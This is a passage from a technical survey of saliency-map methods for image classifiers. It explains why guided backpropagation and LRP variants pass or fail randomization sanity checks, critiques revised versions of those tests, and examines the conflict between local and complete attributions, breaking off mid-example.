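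Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what these rules do in a random network. Their network has one convolutional layer with N filters, a ReLU and a fully connected output layer. If yⱼ is the j-th patch of the image, wᵢ the i-th filter and Vᵢⱼ the weight that connects filter i at patch j to the chosen logit, then

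f(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Vᵢⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · yⱼ)

All the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation c. In the backward pass, each patch receives a sum over the filters, in which each term is an output weight times a filter. The backward rule sets some of these terms to zero. With many filters, the average term is close to its expected value, which is a product of two averages because the output weights and filters are independent.

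| Rule | Average output weight | Average filter | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0 | (c/√(2π)) · yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖ | 0 |
| Deconvolution | c/√(2π) | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | c/√(2π) | (c/√(2π)) · yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖ | (c²/2π) · yⱼ/‖yⱼ‖ |

A filter is active on an image patch only if its dot product with the patch is positive. Averaging many such filters cancels everything except the direction of the patch. In the gradient, positive and negative output weights cancel that direction too, leaving only noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative output weights, so the image remains in the map. The map is the same whichever class's logit is chosen.

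Nie and colleagues state that the map is approximately equal to x. In the table's calculation, the map reproduces each patch divided by its length, so dark areas appear as strongly as bright ones. The map is therefore a version of the image with evened-out contrast, and viewers can still see what is in the picture.

The number of filters needed grows with the size of the filter. For filters with 3 × 3 × 3 weights, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. A fully connected layer needs far more units, because each one takes the whole image as input. In their experiments, a random network with 256 convolutional filters reproduced a photograph of a cat, while a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units produced noise. Even a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units, applied to a smaller version of the photograph, did worse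 than 64 convolutional filters.

Deconvolution needs max-pooling to produce a recognizable image. Max-pooling keeps only the largest output in each small window. That output is usually positive, so pooling mostly selects active units and makes deconvolution behave much like guided backpropagation. The selection is imperfect, which may explain the texture-like patterns in deconvolution maps. In the experiments, adding a pooling layer turned the deconvolution map from noise into a recognizable cat.

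Training changes the map, but only partly. On a random VGG-16, both methods reproduced fine details of the image. On the trained one, guided backpropagation kept mainly the outlines of the object. Learned filters respond to particular patterns such as edges, and patches that activate no filter drop out of the map. To find which layers cause this effect, Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights up to a certain layer and left the rest random. The map lost more of the background with each trained convolutional layer they added. Once all the convolutional layers had trained weights, training the fully connected layers as well made almost no difference.

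They also compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 ImageNet images. The distance between the two maps was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation and deconvolution, in both the trained and the random network. In another test, they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the maps from the other two methods stayed almost the same.

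The two methods' maps show which parts of the image get through the learned convolutional filters, and the network's decision depends on those parts. Nie and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they conclude that the methods are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. However, the maps don't show how the last layers use those parts to choose one class over another.

### Why later layers lose their influence

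LRP and related methods fail for a reason that Sixt and colleagues put into a theorem. It concerns the z⁺ rule, which deep Taylor decomposition uses, along with excitation backpropagation and a common form of LRP (α = 1, β = 0). Each unit j has a relevance score rⱼ and divides it among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions:

rᵢ = Σⱼ ([hᵢwᵢⱼ]⁺ / Σₖ [hₖwₖⱼ]⁺) · rⱼ

Here hᵢ is the activation of the lower unit, wᵢⱼ the weight between the two units, and [·]⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. Because the rule multiplies by hᵢ, which is a pixel value in the first layer, it also includes a multiplication by the input. (Deep Taylor decomposition uses a different rule in that layer.)

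We can write the fractions for each layer as a matrix Z. The map is the product Z₁Z₂…Zₙ applied to a vector containing the chosen logit's value and zeros for all other classes. Every entry of these matrices is nonnegative, and every column sums to 1. Each column of the product Z₁…Zₘ is the map we would get by starting from a single unit in layer m.

Suppose that every layer has two units and the same matrix, with the columns (0.8, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7). The maps that start from the two top units become more alike with every layer:

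| Number of layers | Map from the first unit | Map from the second unit | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0.800, 0.200) | (0.300, 0.700) | 0.61 |
| 2 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.450, 0.550) | 0.89 |
| 3 | (0.650, 0.350) | (0.525, 0.475) | 0.97 |

The gap between the first entries halves with each layer. After ten layers it is below 0.001, and both maps are close to (0.6, 0.4). The map is then nearly the logit times (0.6, 0.4). Later layers can change its scale, or reverse its sign by making the logit negative, but not change its shape. This explains why randomizing the last layer sometimes only flipped the sign.

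Sixt and colleagues describe the process as a shrinking cone. The columns of a non-negative matrix span a cone, which is the set of all mixtures of those columns in non-negative amounts. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix replaces the columns with such mixtures, so the new columns lie inside the old cone. The cone narrows with each layer until it is almost a single direction.

The theorem covers an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices whose sizes stay bounded and whose entries approach a limit. The limit matrix must have no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. Under these conditions, the product of the matrices converges to a rank-1 matrix, c dᵀ. Multiplying any vector v by this matrix gives (dᵀv)c, a multiple of c.

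Two non-negative columns are orthogonal if no row has a non-zero entry in both, so the two upper units share no input. The identity matrix is an example, and multiplying by it never narrows the cone because it mixes nothing. Convolutions are close to this case because units that are far apart receive input from different parts of the image. With 1 × 1 filters, the columns therefore converge separately at each position. With larger filters, the receptive fields overlap after a few layers, so convergence spreads across the image, but more slowly than in fully connected layers.

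Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters more than the limit. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices sized like those in VGG-16. Chains of non-negative matrices converged exponentially fast, even when half the entries were zero. After seven multiplications, the columns were identical up to rounding errors.

### Measuring the convergence

For trained networks, the cosine similarity convergence test replaces the relevance scores at one layer with two vectors of random numbers and passes both down using the saliency method's own rules. At each lower layer, the test measures the cosine of the angle between the two results. A value near 1 means that the starting vectors no longer affect the direction of the result.

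Sixt and colleagues applied the test to 200 ImageNet images on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with five random vectors per image. All the modified methods converged to a cosine of at least 0.99, except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which gives the same map as gradient times input in simple ReLU networks. The LRP variant with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. Convergence did not require a deep network, since the median cosine for the z⁺ rule was above 0.999999 on a six-layer network for small photographs.

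The z⁺ maps for two different classes can be almost identical. For one photograph, the difference between the VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" had an L1 norm of only 0.000371 after rescaling.

In convolutional layers, the researchers computed the cosine separately at each position and took the median. A value near 1 therefore shows that the proportions of the channels at a position are fixed. The amount of relevance each position receives can still vary, and this variation matters for some of the proposed repairs.

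### Why gradients and DeepLIFT escape

The gradient is also a product of matrices, one per layer. But its weights can be positive or negative, so a new column can be the difference between two old ones. In the example above, subtracting the second column from the first gives (0.5, −0.5), which lies outside the cone. The directions need not converge, and in the measurements they did not. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad average true gradients, so this problem does not affect them either.

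DeepLIFT separates positive from negative relevance, but its rule for linear layers mixes them again. Negative relevance in the layer above contributes to a unit's positive relevance through negative weights, so the two don't form separate non-negative chains. Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing to test whether it was preventing convergence. The altered version converged, as the theorem predicts.

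LRP can also include negative contributions. The general αβ rule uses the matrix αZ⁺ − βZ⁻, with α − β = 1, so any α above 1 introduces negative entries. The rule still converged on both networks with the common choice of α = 2 and β = 1, and it converged considerably on ResNet-50 with α = 5 and β = 4. Where the larger values did prevent convergence, the maps were noisier.

The theorem does not cover all the methods that failed. For PatternAttribution, Sixt and colleagues base their argument on measurements of a single set of matrices. Guided backpropagation applies a ReLU to the derivatives, so its backward pass is not a chain of fixed matrices, but it also converged.

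### One explanation for both failures

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) traces the behaviour of both guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule to their removal of negative terms at the ReLUs. The weight vectors of active units point to the same side as the input, but a negative derivative reverses them. Removing the negative terms leaves only vectors on the input's side, and if there are enough of them, spread in all directions on that side, their sum points roughly along the input. Zheng and colleagues prove this for a single hidden layer. They also prove, under further assumptions, that a backward signal aligned with a layer's activations produces better alignment in the layer below.

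This argument requires the weights to favour no direction, but they do not have to be normally distributed. Zheng and colleagues tested it on VGG-16 by drawing weights from different distributions. Weights from a ring-shaped distribution, which favours no direction, aligned the map with the image about as closely as normal weights did. Weights drawn uniformly and independently, which favour the corners of a cube, aligned it much less closely. When the researchers replaced the gradient's rule with a modified one, layer by layer from the top, the cosine between map and image rose steadily, and it rose further in random networks than in trained ones.

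Zheng and colleagues also present an experiment against the rank-1 explanation. They removed most of the weights instead of randomizing them, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a fully connected layer and the first row and column of each convolutional filter. The maps lost much of their content, which the researchers argue should not happen if the map is invariant to every change in the later layers.

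The experiment is less decisive than they suggest, because after such a removal many units have no inputs left or share none with other units, and the theorem excludes these cases. Another of their results fits both explanations. They started the backward pass from only the largest 10% of a layer's activations, or only the smallest 10% of those above zero, and for high layers the maps were almost the same. A chain close to rank 1 would also produce this. Unlike the theorem, the alignment argument does describe what the common direction looks like.

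### Repairs and their limits

One proposed fix for LRP uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights then changes the maps, but Sixt and colleagues found that mostly their local strength changed. The fully connected layers can make one part of the image count more than another, but convergence in the convolutional layers fixes the details within each part. On ResNet-50, even the coarse pattern hardly changes. The network averages each feature map before its only fully connected layer, so every position receives the same signal in the backward pass, and the last convolutional layers work on a grid of 7 × 7 positions.

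Contrastive LRP computes one map for the chosen class and one for all the others, scales each so that its scores add up to 1, and subtracts the second from the first. If the chain had converged completely, the difference would be zero. The result shows only the small part that has not converged, and rescaling for display makes it look large. Contrastive excitation backpropagation instead changes the rule in the final layer so that negative weights count against the class. This introduces negative entries and makes the maps depend more on the class, but it changes only one layer. Sixt and colleagues expect the maps to become insensitive again in a network with more fully connected layers.

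Researchers who helped to develop LRP have since accepted that the collapse happens. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticized the randomization tests without discussing the theorem. But Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, acknowledge that some backward rules lose rank under certain conditions, and treat this as one end of a trade-off. They study a version of LRP in which a unit k divides its relevance among its inputs j in proportion to

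aⱼ(wⱼₖ + γwⱼₖ⁺)

where aⱼ is the activation of the input and wⱼₖ⁺ the positive part of the weight. With γ = 0 this is the basic rule, which gives noisy maps. As γ grows, it approaches the z⁺ rule.

To measure the trade-off, they put the maps for all outputs side by side in a matrix, after dividing each by the sum of its scores. They then compute the matrix's singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how strongly it acts along independent directions. A small σ₁ means that the maps are stable. If all the others are zero, every class has the same map up to scale. Their combined score is

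√(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁

which equals exactly 1 for a matrix of rank 1. On 100 ImageNet images and VGG-16, the maps were noisy but specific to the class at γ = 0.005. At γ = 0.3 they were clean but much less specific. The best compromise was γ = 0.04, with a median score of 1.24.

This suggests that a careful choice of γ can keep LRP from collapsing completely, but the score is hard to compare across methods. Integrated gradients scored 1.26 on the same task, and SmoothGrad, which averages true gradients, scored 1.00 on MNIST, as if all its maps were identical. This is probably because each map is divided by the sum of its scores. If the positive and negative scores in a map almost cancel, the sum is close to zero, and dividing by it makes that map outweigh all the others.

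Other common measures of quality also fail to guard against the collapse. Maess and colleagues also used pixel flipping, which removes the highest-scoring pixels and records how far the output falls, and entropy, which is low when a map concentrates on few pixels. For LRP on ImageNet, the scores on both measures were best at γ = 0.3, where the maps may no longer distinguish between classes.

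## What a passed or failed randomization test proves

Randomization tests detect maps that barely differ between classes, even though such maps can score well on pixel flipping and entropy. But the tests only check whether a map changes when the network does. A map can pass without being correct, that is, without giving high scores to the pixels that the network's output depends on and low scores to the others.

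### Sensitivity and correctness

A useless saliency map can pass the weight test. Suppose someone moves every score in a gradient map to a different pixel, using the same shuffle for all images and networks. The scores are now in the wrong places, but the rank correlation between the trained and randomized networks' maps is unchanged because both maps were shuffled in the same way. By this measure, the shuffled map passes whenever the original gradient map does. A map of random numbers drawn anew each time also passes, although it depends on neither the network nor the image.

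Sarpong and Commey call both randomization tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be uninformative. *Playing the Network Backward* notes the same limitation in its own results, because a map can be sensitive to the parameters without being faithful.

Adebayo and colleagues infer from a failed test that a method is inadequate for debugging a model or for finding outliers in the data. This inference assumes that correct maps of the two networks would differ. Suppose the networks compute f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ and g(x) = −6x₁ − 2x₂ + 5 on an image with a thousand other pixels that neither function uses. Their outputs are quite different, and the gradient is exactly right for both. But the absolute values of the two gradients rank the pixels identically, so the maps have a rank correlation of 1.

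### Images with two objects

Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the usual data sets violate this assumption. The digit is the only thing in an MNIST image, so a trained network's map should highlight it. A random network's map may too, because a random network can already represent the image quite well. ImageNet photographs also tend to show a single object in the middle. The task may therefore make the trained and random networks' maps similar, whatever the saliency method.

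Yona and Greenfeld describe this as confounding. The task determines how people train the network, and it also determines which images they test it on, so comparing maps on one task's images cannot separate the two influences. Their remedy is to average over tasks. If S(x; M) is the map for image x and network M, the effect of training is

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(T = t | X = x)

where Mₜ is a network trained on task t and M′ is a random one. With only the standard task in the sum, this is the original weight test.

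The first experiment used a new task built from MNIST, in which the bottom half of each digit is deleted with probability 1/2 and a network learns to tell damaged digits from intact ones. If the new task and the standard MNIST task are equally likely, an intact digit comes from the standard task with probability 2/3 and from the new one with probability 1/3. For guided backpropagation, the difference between the maps is close to zero on the standard task but large on the new one, so the sum of the differences weighted by these probabilities is not zero.

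They then put two objects into each image. They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing, at random, to MNIST digits. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy. For photographs, they split ten ImageNet classes into two groups of five and placed a picture from each group side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label was always the class from the first group, here the espresso. They trained a ResNet-18 further on these pairs, and it reached about 77% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing among the five labels.

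The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed the modified test. For the networks trained on digits with shapes, their maps highlighted whichever object determined the label. For the photographs, the maps of the further-trained network highlighted only the espresso, while those of a random ResNet-18 and of the original ImageNet network covered both pictures. Yona and Greenfeld therefore see no reason to prefer one method to the other, and they suspect that the test is too weak to distinguish between the many existing methods.

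Their evidence consists of example maps, without similarity scores. A bigger limitation is that they compare networks that can differ in every layer. Nie and colleagues showed that guided backpropagation depends on the learned convolutional filters, and filters that respond to rectangles are of little use for naming digits, so the maps could differ because of the filters alone. The method can therefore reveal which object a network has learned to use, which helps someone who suspects that a classifier relies on the snow behind a wolf. But the experiment does not show that the map depends on the layers that choose between classes. Testing that would require a network that recognizes both objects and a comparison of its maps for the two classes. Guided backpropagation did badly on this kind of comparison in Nie and colleagues' experiments.

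### What survives when the top layers are random

Two tests of saliency maps contradict each other. Guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP do worse than gradient methods on a test that randomizes the network's weights, but better on one that blurs the highest-scoring regions of the image and measures how far the probability of the class falls. Binder and colleagues trace part of the contradiction to the order in which the first test randomizes the layers, starting at the output.

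Partway through the cascade, the network is f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers, still as trained, and g is the randomized layers above them. If φ does not respond to a pixel, neither does f, whatever g is, so a correct map must give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization. In one experiment, researchers randomized VGG-16 from layer 12 up to the output and drew LRP maps for five sets of random weights. Lake surfaces, skin and grass remained irrelevant in all of them. These areas already had low scores in a map of the summed activations at layer 12, which does not involve the random layers.

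Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose that a unit receives a group L of large activations and a group S of small ones, that every large one is at least K times every small one, and that the weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0. If the large activations add up to a positive contribution, the probability that the small ones contribute at least as much is no higher than

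(1/π) · arctan(√(|S|/|L|) / K)

where |S| and |L| are the sizes of the groups. (Binder and colleagues state the result without the condition, but then the probability is half as large.) For groups of equal size and K = 5, this gives 6%. If there are a hundred times as many small activations as large ones, it gives 35%, so the argument is much weaker when only a few activations are large.

Binder and colleagues connect activations to maps by using the fact that, for some methods, an input that contributes more to a unit also gets a larger score. They prove this for gradient times input, Shapley values (which average a feature's contribution over all combinations of the other features) and one form of LRP. Their proof does not cover the plain gradient, whose score for each input of a unit includes the weight but not the activation, so strong activations do not affect its maps in the same way.

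Networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, preserve even more. When the researchers randomized a single late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits of the thousand classes still correlated strongly with their original values. LRP can split its map into the part that runs through the skip connection, which hardly changed, and the part that runs through the random weights, which changed a great deal but was too weak to alter the total much. Because the network's function had stayed largely the same, a correct map should stay largely the same too.

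These arguments are convincing for single layers and for the early steps of a cascade, but they do not account for every failure. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) found that randomizing only the top layer of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 reduced accuracy to about 0.1%, the level of chance, so the networks' decisions had changed completely. Shared low scores on a lake also cannot explain why z⁺ maps for a cat and a dog are practically identical in the areas with high scores. We should expect a correct map to keep some similarity after randomization, but near-identity needs another explanation, such as the rank-1 theorem of Sixt and colleagues.

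Binder and colleagues do not dispute that maps should respond to the parameters. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomization changes a method's maps at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Zheng and colleagues defend the failing methods on different grounds, arguing that a map from guided backpropagation or LRP represents the input information the network uses in its decision, and that people are wrong to read it as a score for each pixel. This reading fits the evidence on learned filters, but anyone who accepts it can no longer use the map to find out how much a pixel counted for a particular class.

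### Noise and the choice of similarity measure

Randomness in a map can also make it look better than it is. Binder and colleagues prove that if the average score of each patch is fixed and the covariance between the maps is not negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, as it is for unrelated noise.

A simple model shows how strong the effect can be. Let a map be the sum of a pattern that is the same for every network, with variance s², and noise with variance n² that is independent from one network to the next. The correlation between the maps of two networks is then

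ρ = s² / (s² + n²)

Without noise, the correlation is 1 and the method fails. If the noise has four times the variance of the pattern, the correlation falls to 0.2 and the method seems to pass, even though the pattern is no more sensitive to the weights than before.

Binder and colleagues apply this argument to gradients, which in deep ReLU networks vary across an image much like noise. The comparison is only partly fair. A plain gradient contains no random numbers, so if two networks have different gradients at an image, their functions differ near it. The gradient may still be of little use for predicting what would happen if a whole object disappeared, because that change takes the image far outside its linear region.

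Other measures err in the opposite direction and can make a very uniform map seem to fail the test even if its ranking of the image patches has changed completely. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a compact vision transformer for medical images that produces its own explanation map. After full randomization, the rank correlation between the new and original maps was negative, and their top 10% of patches overlapped by 0.109, where chance would give 0.10. Their cosine similarity was still 0.963, because the maps are smooth and have no negative scores. For two unrelated maps with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the cosine is about μ²/(μ² + σ²), which is 0.96 if σ is a fifth of μ.

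One remedy is to measure how similar the maps would be anyway. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) does this for a weather model that works on a graph instead of a grid of pixels. It randomizes all the weights at once, with five different seeds, and makes four comparisons:

- the trained model's map with a random model's map
- two random models' maps with each other
- the trained model's map with the input
- a random model's map with the input

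Comparing two random models shows how much similarity comes from the input and the architecture alone. On the weather model, integrated gradients and gradient times input both did well, for 50 randomly chosen predictions and for the 50 with the largest errors. Both methods multiply by the input, so the multiplication does little harm here, as with the text classifier of Kokhlikyan and colleagues.

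Such controls are also useful for language classifiers. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained two classifiers on sequences with random labels, and the highest-scoring token still fell systematically at certain positions or on certain punctuation marks.

Some researchers have changed their practice because of these criticisms. *Playing the Network Backward* leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues. *Hidden Monotonicity* treats the weight test only as a complementary diagnostic, and its maps fail that test. By the argument above, though, intact lower layers are not enough to explain near-identical maps.

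### Two revised versions of the test

In *Sanity Checks Revisited*, Hedström et al. (2023) tried to repair the weight test instead of restricting its use. They proposed a smoothed version and a version that measures complexity. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* examines both on ImageNet, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

The smoothed version of the test makes 50 copies of the image with random noise added, averages the 50 resulting maps for each network, and then compares the trained network's average with the randomized network's. Averaging removes much of the noise in the maps, so noise lowers their similarity less. The researchers also randomized the layers from the input upwards, so that no trained lower layers remained to pass on their strong activations.

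As expected, smoothing raised the SSIM of gradient methods considerably and hardly changed it for guided backpropagation and z⁺ LRP. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. By this estimate, noise accounts for only about a tenth of the largest difference. Smoothing also turns a plain gradient into something close to SmoothGrad, so the map being tested is not the one a user would see.

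The other version does not compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into 100 bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram,

ξ = −Σ p_b log p_b

where p_b is the share of pixels in bin b. If e is the map of the trained network and ê that of a completely random one, the method's score is

(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

A positive score means the map became more complex. With four bins, for example, a map with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% has an entropy of 0.94, and one with equal shares has an entropy of 1.39. A change from the first to the second raises the entropy by 47%, which gives a score of 0.47. A map of random numbers has about the same histogram whether the network is trained or not, so it scores close to zero, and noise alone no longer gets a good score.

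This version ranks guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of what Adebayo and colleagues found. None of the ten methods was best on every combination of network and data set. The researchers also included random attributions, which should come last. These scored lower than under the original test, but in some settings LRP-ε, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad did slightly worse than the random attributions.

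The new ranking is not good evidence that guided backpropagation explains decisions better. A histogram doesn't record where the scores are, so a map that moved from the dog to the cat without changing its distribution of scores would get a zero. A plain gradient map may already look like noise for the trained network, which leaves little room for its entropy to rise. This version of the test also assumes that a random network deserves a more complex map. The untrained one-filter network discussed earlier is a counterexample, because its correct gradient can be a clean edge map.

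Hedström and colleagues checked the reliability of the three tests by disturbing the images and the networks, first slightly, which should not change the results, and then severely, which should. They scored each test from 0 to 1. Across 16 combinations of data, network and saliency methods, the entropy version scored highest nine times and the smoothed version seven times. The original test never did, but the margins were often small and no test scored above 0.74. A test can also score well and still measure the wrong thing.

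Randomizing the layers from the bottom changed the maps from all methods more than randomizing from the top did. This included the maps from guided backpropagation and z⁺ LRP, which had seemed almost unaffected by randomization from the top. Accuracy fell to chance at the first step in either order. Hedström and colleagues consider randomization from the bottom more effective because it disrupts the whole computation, and conclude that all the methods pass a simple yes-or-no test of sensitivity.

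Randomizing layers from the first up tests something different from randomizing them from the last down. Guided backpropagation is known to depend on the first layer's filters, so its maps should change when that layer is randomized. That change does not show that the maps depend on how the last layers choose a class, which is better tested by starting from the last layer. Reporting that a method passed is of limited use without stating which layers were randomized.

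### Comparing trained networks with each other

Nobody would use a network with random weights, and Binder and colleagues doubt that its maps bear on any practical question. In *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023) instead compared networks trained with different hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training, such as the learning rate. They used 30,000 small convolutional networks for each data set.

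A hyperparameter can affect a saliency map indirectly, by changing the prediction the map is meant to explain, or directly, without changing the prediction. If maps mainly explain predictions, most of the influence should be indirect.

For a given image, Karimi and colleagues treat a change of hyperparameters like a medical treatment and measure its effect on the prediction and on the map. A prediction is a short list of probabilities and a map is a large grid of scores, so they need a way to measure changes in both. They use kernels, functions k(a, b) that measure how similar two objects are. A kernel defines a distance between an outcome a under one setting and an outcome b under another:

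d(a, b)² = k(a, a) + k(b, b) − 2k(a, b)

They then check whether the treatments that strongly affect the prediction also strongly affect the map. As an ideal case, they include an artificial explanation that repeats the prediction. To separate the two routes, they also permute the predictions, which breaks the link between each prediction and its map.

The correlations between the two effects reached at most about 0.5, so changes in the prediction linearly account for at most about a quarter of the variation in how much the maps change. For Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, most of the influence came directly from the hyperparameters. The researchers also grouped the networks by accuracy and found that the gap to the ideal case was larger in the more accurate groups, which contain the networks people are most likely to use.

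This is a finer measurement than a weight test because it measures how strongly maps and predictions are related across thousands of working networks. But the networks are small, so the numbers may not carry over to large classifiers. Part of the trend with accuracy may also arise because accurate networks mostly agree on the right class, which leaves little variation in their predictions for the maps to correlate with.

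The ideal case is also too strict a standard of correctness. Two networks can both give a photograph a 95% probability of showing a wolf, one because of the animal and the other because of the snow. Correct maps would have to differ even though the predictions are the same. Hyperparameters can influence which features a network learns, so some of the direct influence that Karimi and colleagues measured may be what a good map should show.

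## Why one score per pixel cannot be both local and complete

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, distinguish two ideas of what makes a pixel matter, both of which researchers use. Under the local idea, a pixel matters if a small change to it has a large effect on the output. Under the global idea, it matters if it contributes a large part of the output, so the scores of all the pixels should together account for the entire output. In practical networks, the two ideas nearly always pick out different pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that this conflict is unavoidable because no saliency map can satisfy even weak versions of both ideas. Their proof has a gap, but a mild extra assumption closes it.

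### Weak dependence and completeness

The local property is weak dependence. Take a piecewise-linear function, such as a ReLU network, with

f(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ for x in Uᵢ

where the regions Uᵢ are open connected sets. A map S has weak dependence on the input if S(x) is the same for every x in Uᵢ and depends only on wᵢ and bᵢ.

The global property is completeness, which has two forms. A map is

- complete if there is a function φ with φ(S(x), x) = f(x) for all f and x
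- complete with a baseline x₀ if there is a function φ with φ(S(x), S₀(x₀), x, x₀) = f(x) − f(x₀) for all f, x and x₀, where S₀(x₀) is the baseline's own map

In both forms, φ must use S(x), and the same φ must work for every network. The NeurIPS reviews of *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) include the objection that choosing φ(S(x), x) = f(x) would make any map complete. The published definition rules this out because that φ would differ from network to network.

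Usually φ adds up the scores, as with integrated gradients, but the definition requires much less. A map with f(x) at the first pixel and zeros elsewhere is complete but explains nothing. *Soft Local Completeness* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the ordinary version, in which the scores must add up to the right total, because anyone can rescale a poor map to meet this condition. Completeness alone is therefore little evidence that a map is good, but the impossibility result is stronger because even such an undemanding condition conflicts with weak dependence.

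| Map | Same throughout a linear region? | Complete? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input-gradient | yes | no |
| Guided backpropagation, deconvolution | yes | no |
| Gradient times input | no | no |
| SmoothGrad | no | no |
| Grad-CAM | no | no |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | no | with a baseline |
| Deep Taylor decomposition | no | yes |

Adding 5 to a logit changes none of its derivatives, so a method that uses only derivatives of f can recover differences between values of f but not f(x) itself. Integrated gradients therefore need a baseline to compare x with. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline where the network's output is close to zero, so that the difference between the outputs at x and at the baseline is nearly f(x).

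Guided backpropagation and deconvolution produce maps that are constant within a region, but the maps depend on how the network computes the function, and not only on w and b. For example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) are the same function, with w = 1 and b = 0 for positive x. Both methods give x a score of 1 in a network that computes the first expression and 2 in one that computes the second, because they drop the negative derivative. Srinivas and Fleuret are therefore only half right that these methods have weak dependence.

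### The counting argument

Suppose an image consists of D numbers. Within one region, f has D + 1 parameters: the D entries of wᵢ and the constant bᵢ. A map has only D scores. The proof for the form without a baseline goes like this:

1. Fix the regions and consider all functions that are linear on each of them.
2. By weak dependence, the map on Uᵢ is a function of wᵢ and bᵢ, so it turns D + 1 numbers into D numbers.
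3. Two different sets of parameters, (w, b) and (w′, b′), must therefore share a map S.
4. By completeness, φ(S, x) equals both w·x + b and w′·x + b′ for every x in Uᵢ.
5. Two linear functions that agree on an open set are identical, which contradicts step 3.

The input-gradient of both 2x + 1 and 2x − 5 is 2, but at x = 3 the functions output 7 and 1. No φ can return both 7 and 1 from the same saliency map, 2, and the same input, 3.

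Step 3 does not follow from counting, because two numbers can be encoded one-to-one in a single number. If w = 0.27 and b = 0.51, we can alternate their digits to get the single score 0.2571. Anyone who knows the rule can separate the digits again and compute w·x + b. To encode numbers of any size or sign, we can first map the whole number line one-to-one into the interval between 0 and 1. With D pixels, we only need to encode b in the first pixel's score, along with that pixel's weight. This map has weak dependence and is complete, so the proposition is false as Srinivas and Fleuret state it.

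This map is undesirable because its score can jump when w barely changes. With b = 0.5555, the score is 0.15959595 for w = 0.1999 and 0.25050505 for w = 0.2000. A change of 0.0001 in w moves the score by about 0.09, and with more digits an even smaller change would move it just as far.

Step 3 holds if we also require the map to vary continuously with w and b, because Brouwer's theorem on the invariance of domain (1912) implies that no continuous function from D + 1 dimensions into D is one-to-one. With a single pixel, as (w, b) moves once around a circle in the plane, the score changes continuously and returns to its starting value, so two different points on the circle must have the same score. Continuity is a mild assumption. The input-gradient, S = w, satisfies it, and anyone who reads scores as strengths already needs it, because two almost identical functions should not get very different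 maps.

With a baseline in another region Uⱼ, the quantity to recover is

f(x) − f(x₀) = wᵢ·x − wⱼ·x₀ + (bᵢ − bⱼ)

The two maps together have 2D scores, and this expression has 2D + 1 unknowns. Srinivas and Fleuret change the function on both regions, but it is enough to change it on Uᵢ, to another function with the same map, and leave Uⱼ alone. (The pieces of a ReLU network have to meet at their borders. If Uᵢ and Uⱼ do not touch, the pieces between them can make up the difference.)

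Srinivas and Fleuret list two exceptions, which they call corner cases. The first is a ReLU network without bias terms, where every bᵢ is zero, so the gradient fully determines the function within a region. The second occurs when the image and the baseline lie in the same linear region, as they always do in a linear model. The constants then cancel and f(x) − f(x₀) = w·(x − x₀). The second is indeed a corner case, since a photograph and a black image will hardly ever share a linear region of a large network.

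A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has D = 150,528, so the map lacks only one number in 150,529, but that number can account for the whole output. In the small network of Serra and colleagues, for example, the output at (2, 1) was 12, and all of it came from the constant. The conflict disappears without the rule of one score per pixel, because the pair (w, b) is constant within a region and gives f(x) exactly. Full-gradients, the solution that Srinivas and Fleuret propose, also divide the constant among the network's biases.

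### A ranking that changes within one region

To show what completeness costs, Srinivas and Fleuret apply integrated gradients to a function of two inputs:

- f = x₁ + 3x₂ if both inputs are at most 1
- f = 3x₁ + x₂ if both are greater than 1
- f = 0 otherwise

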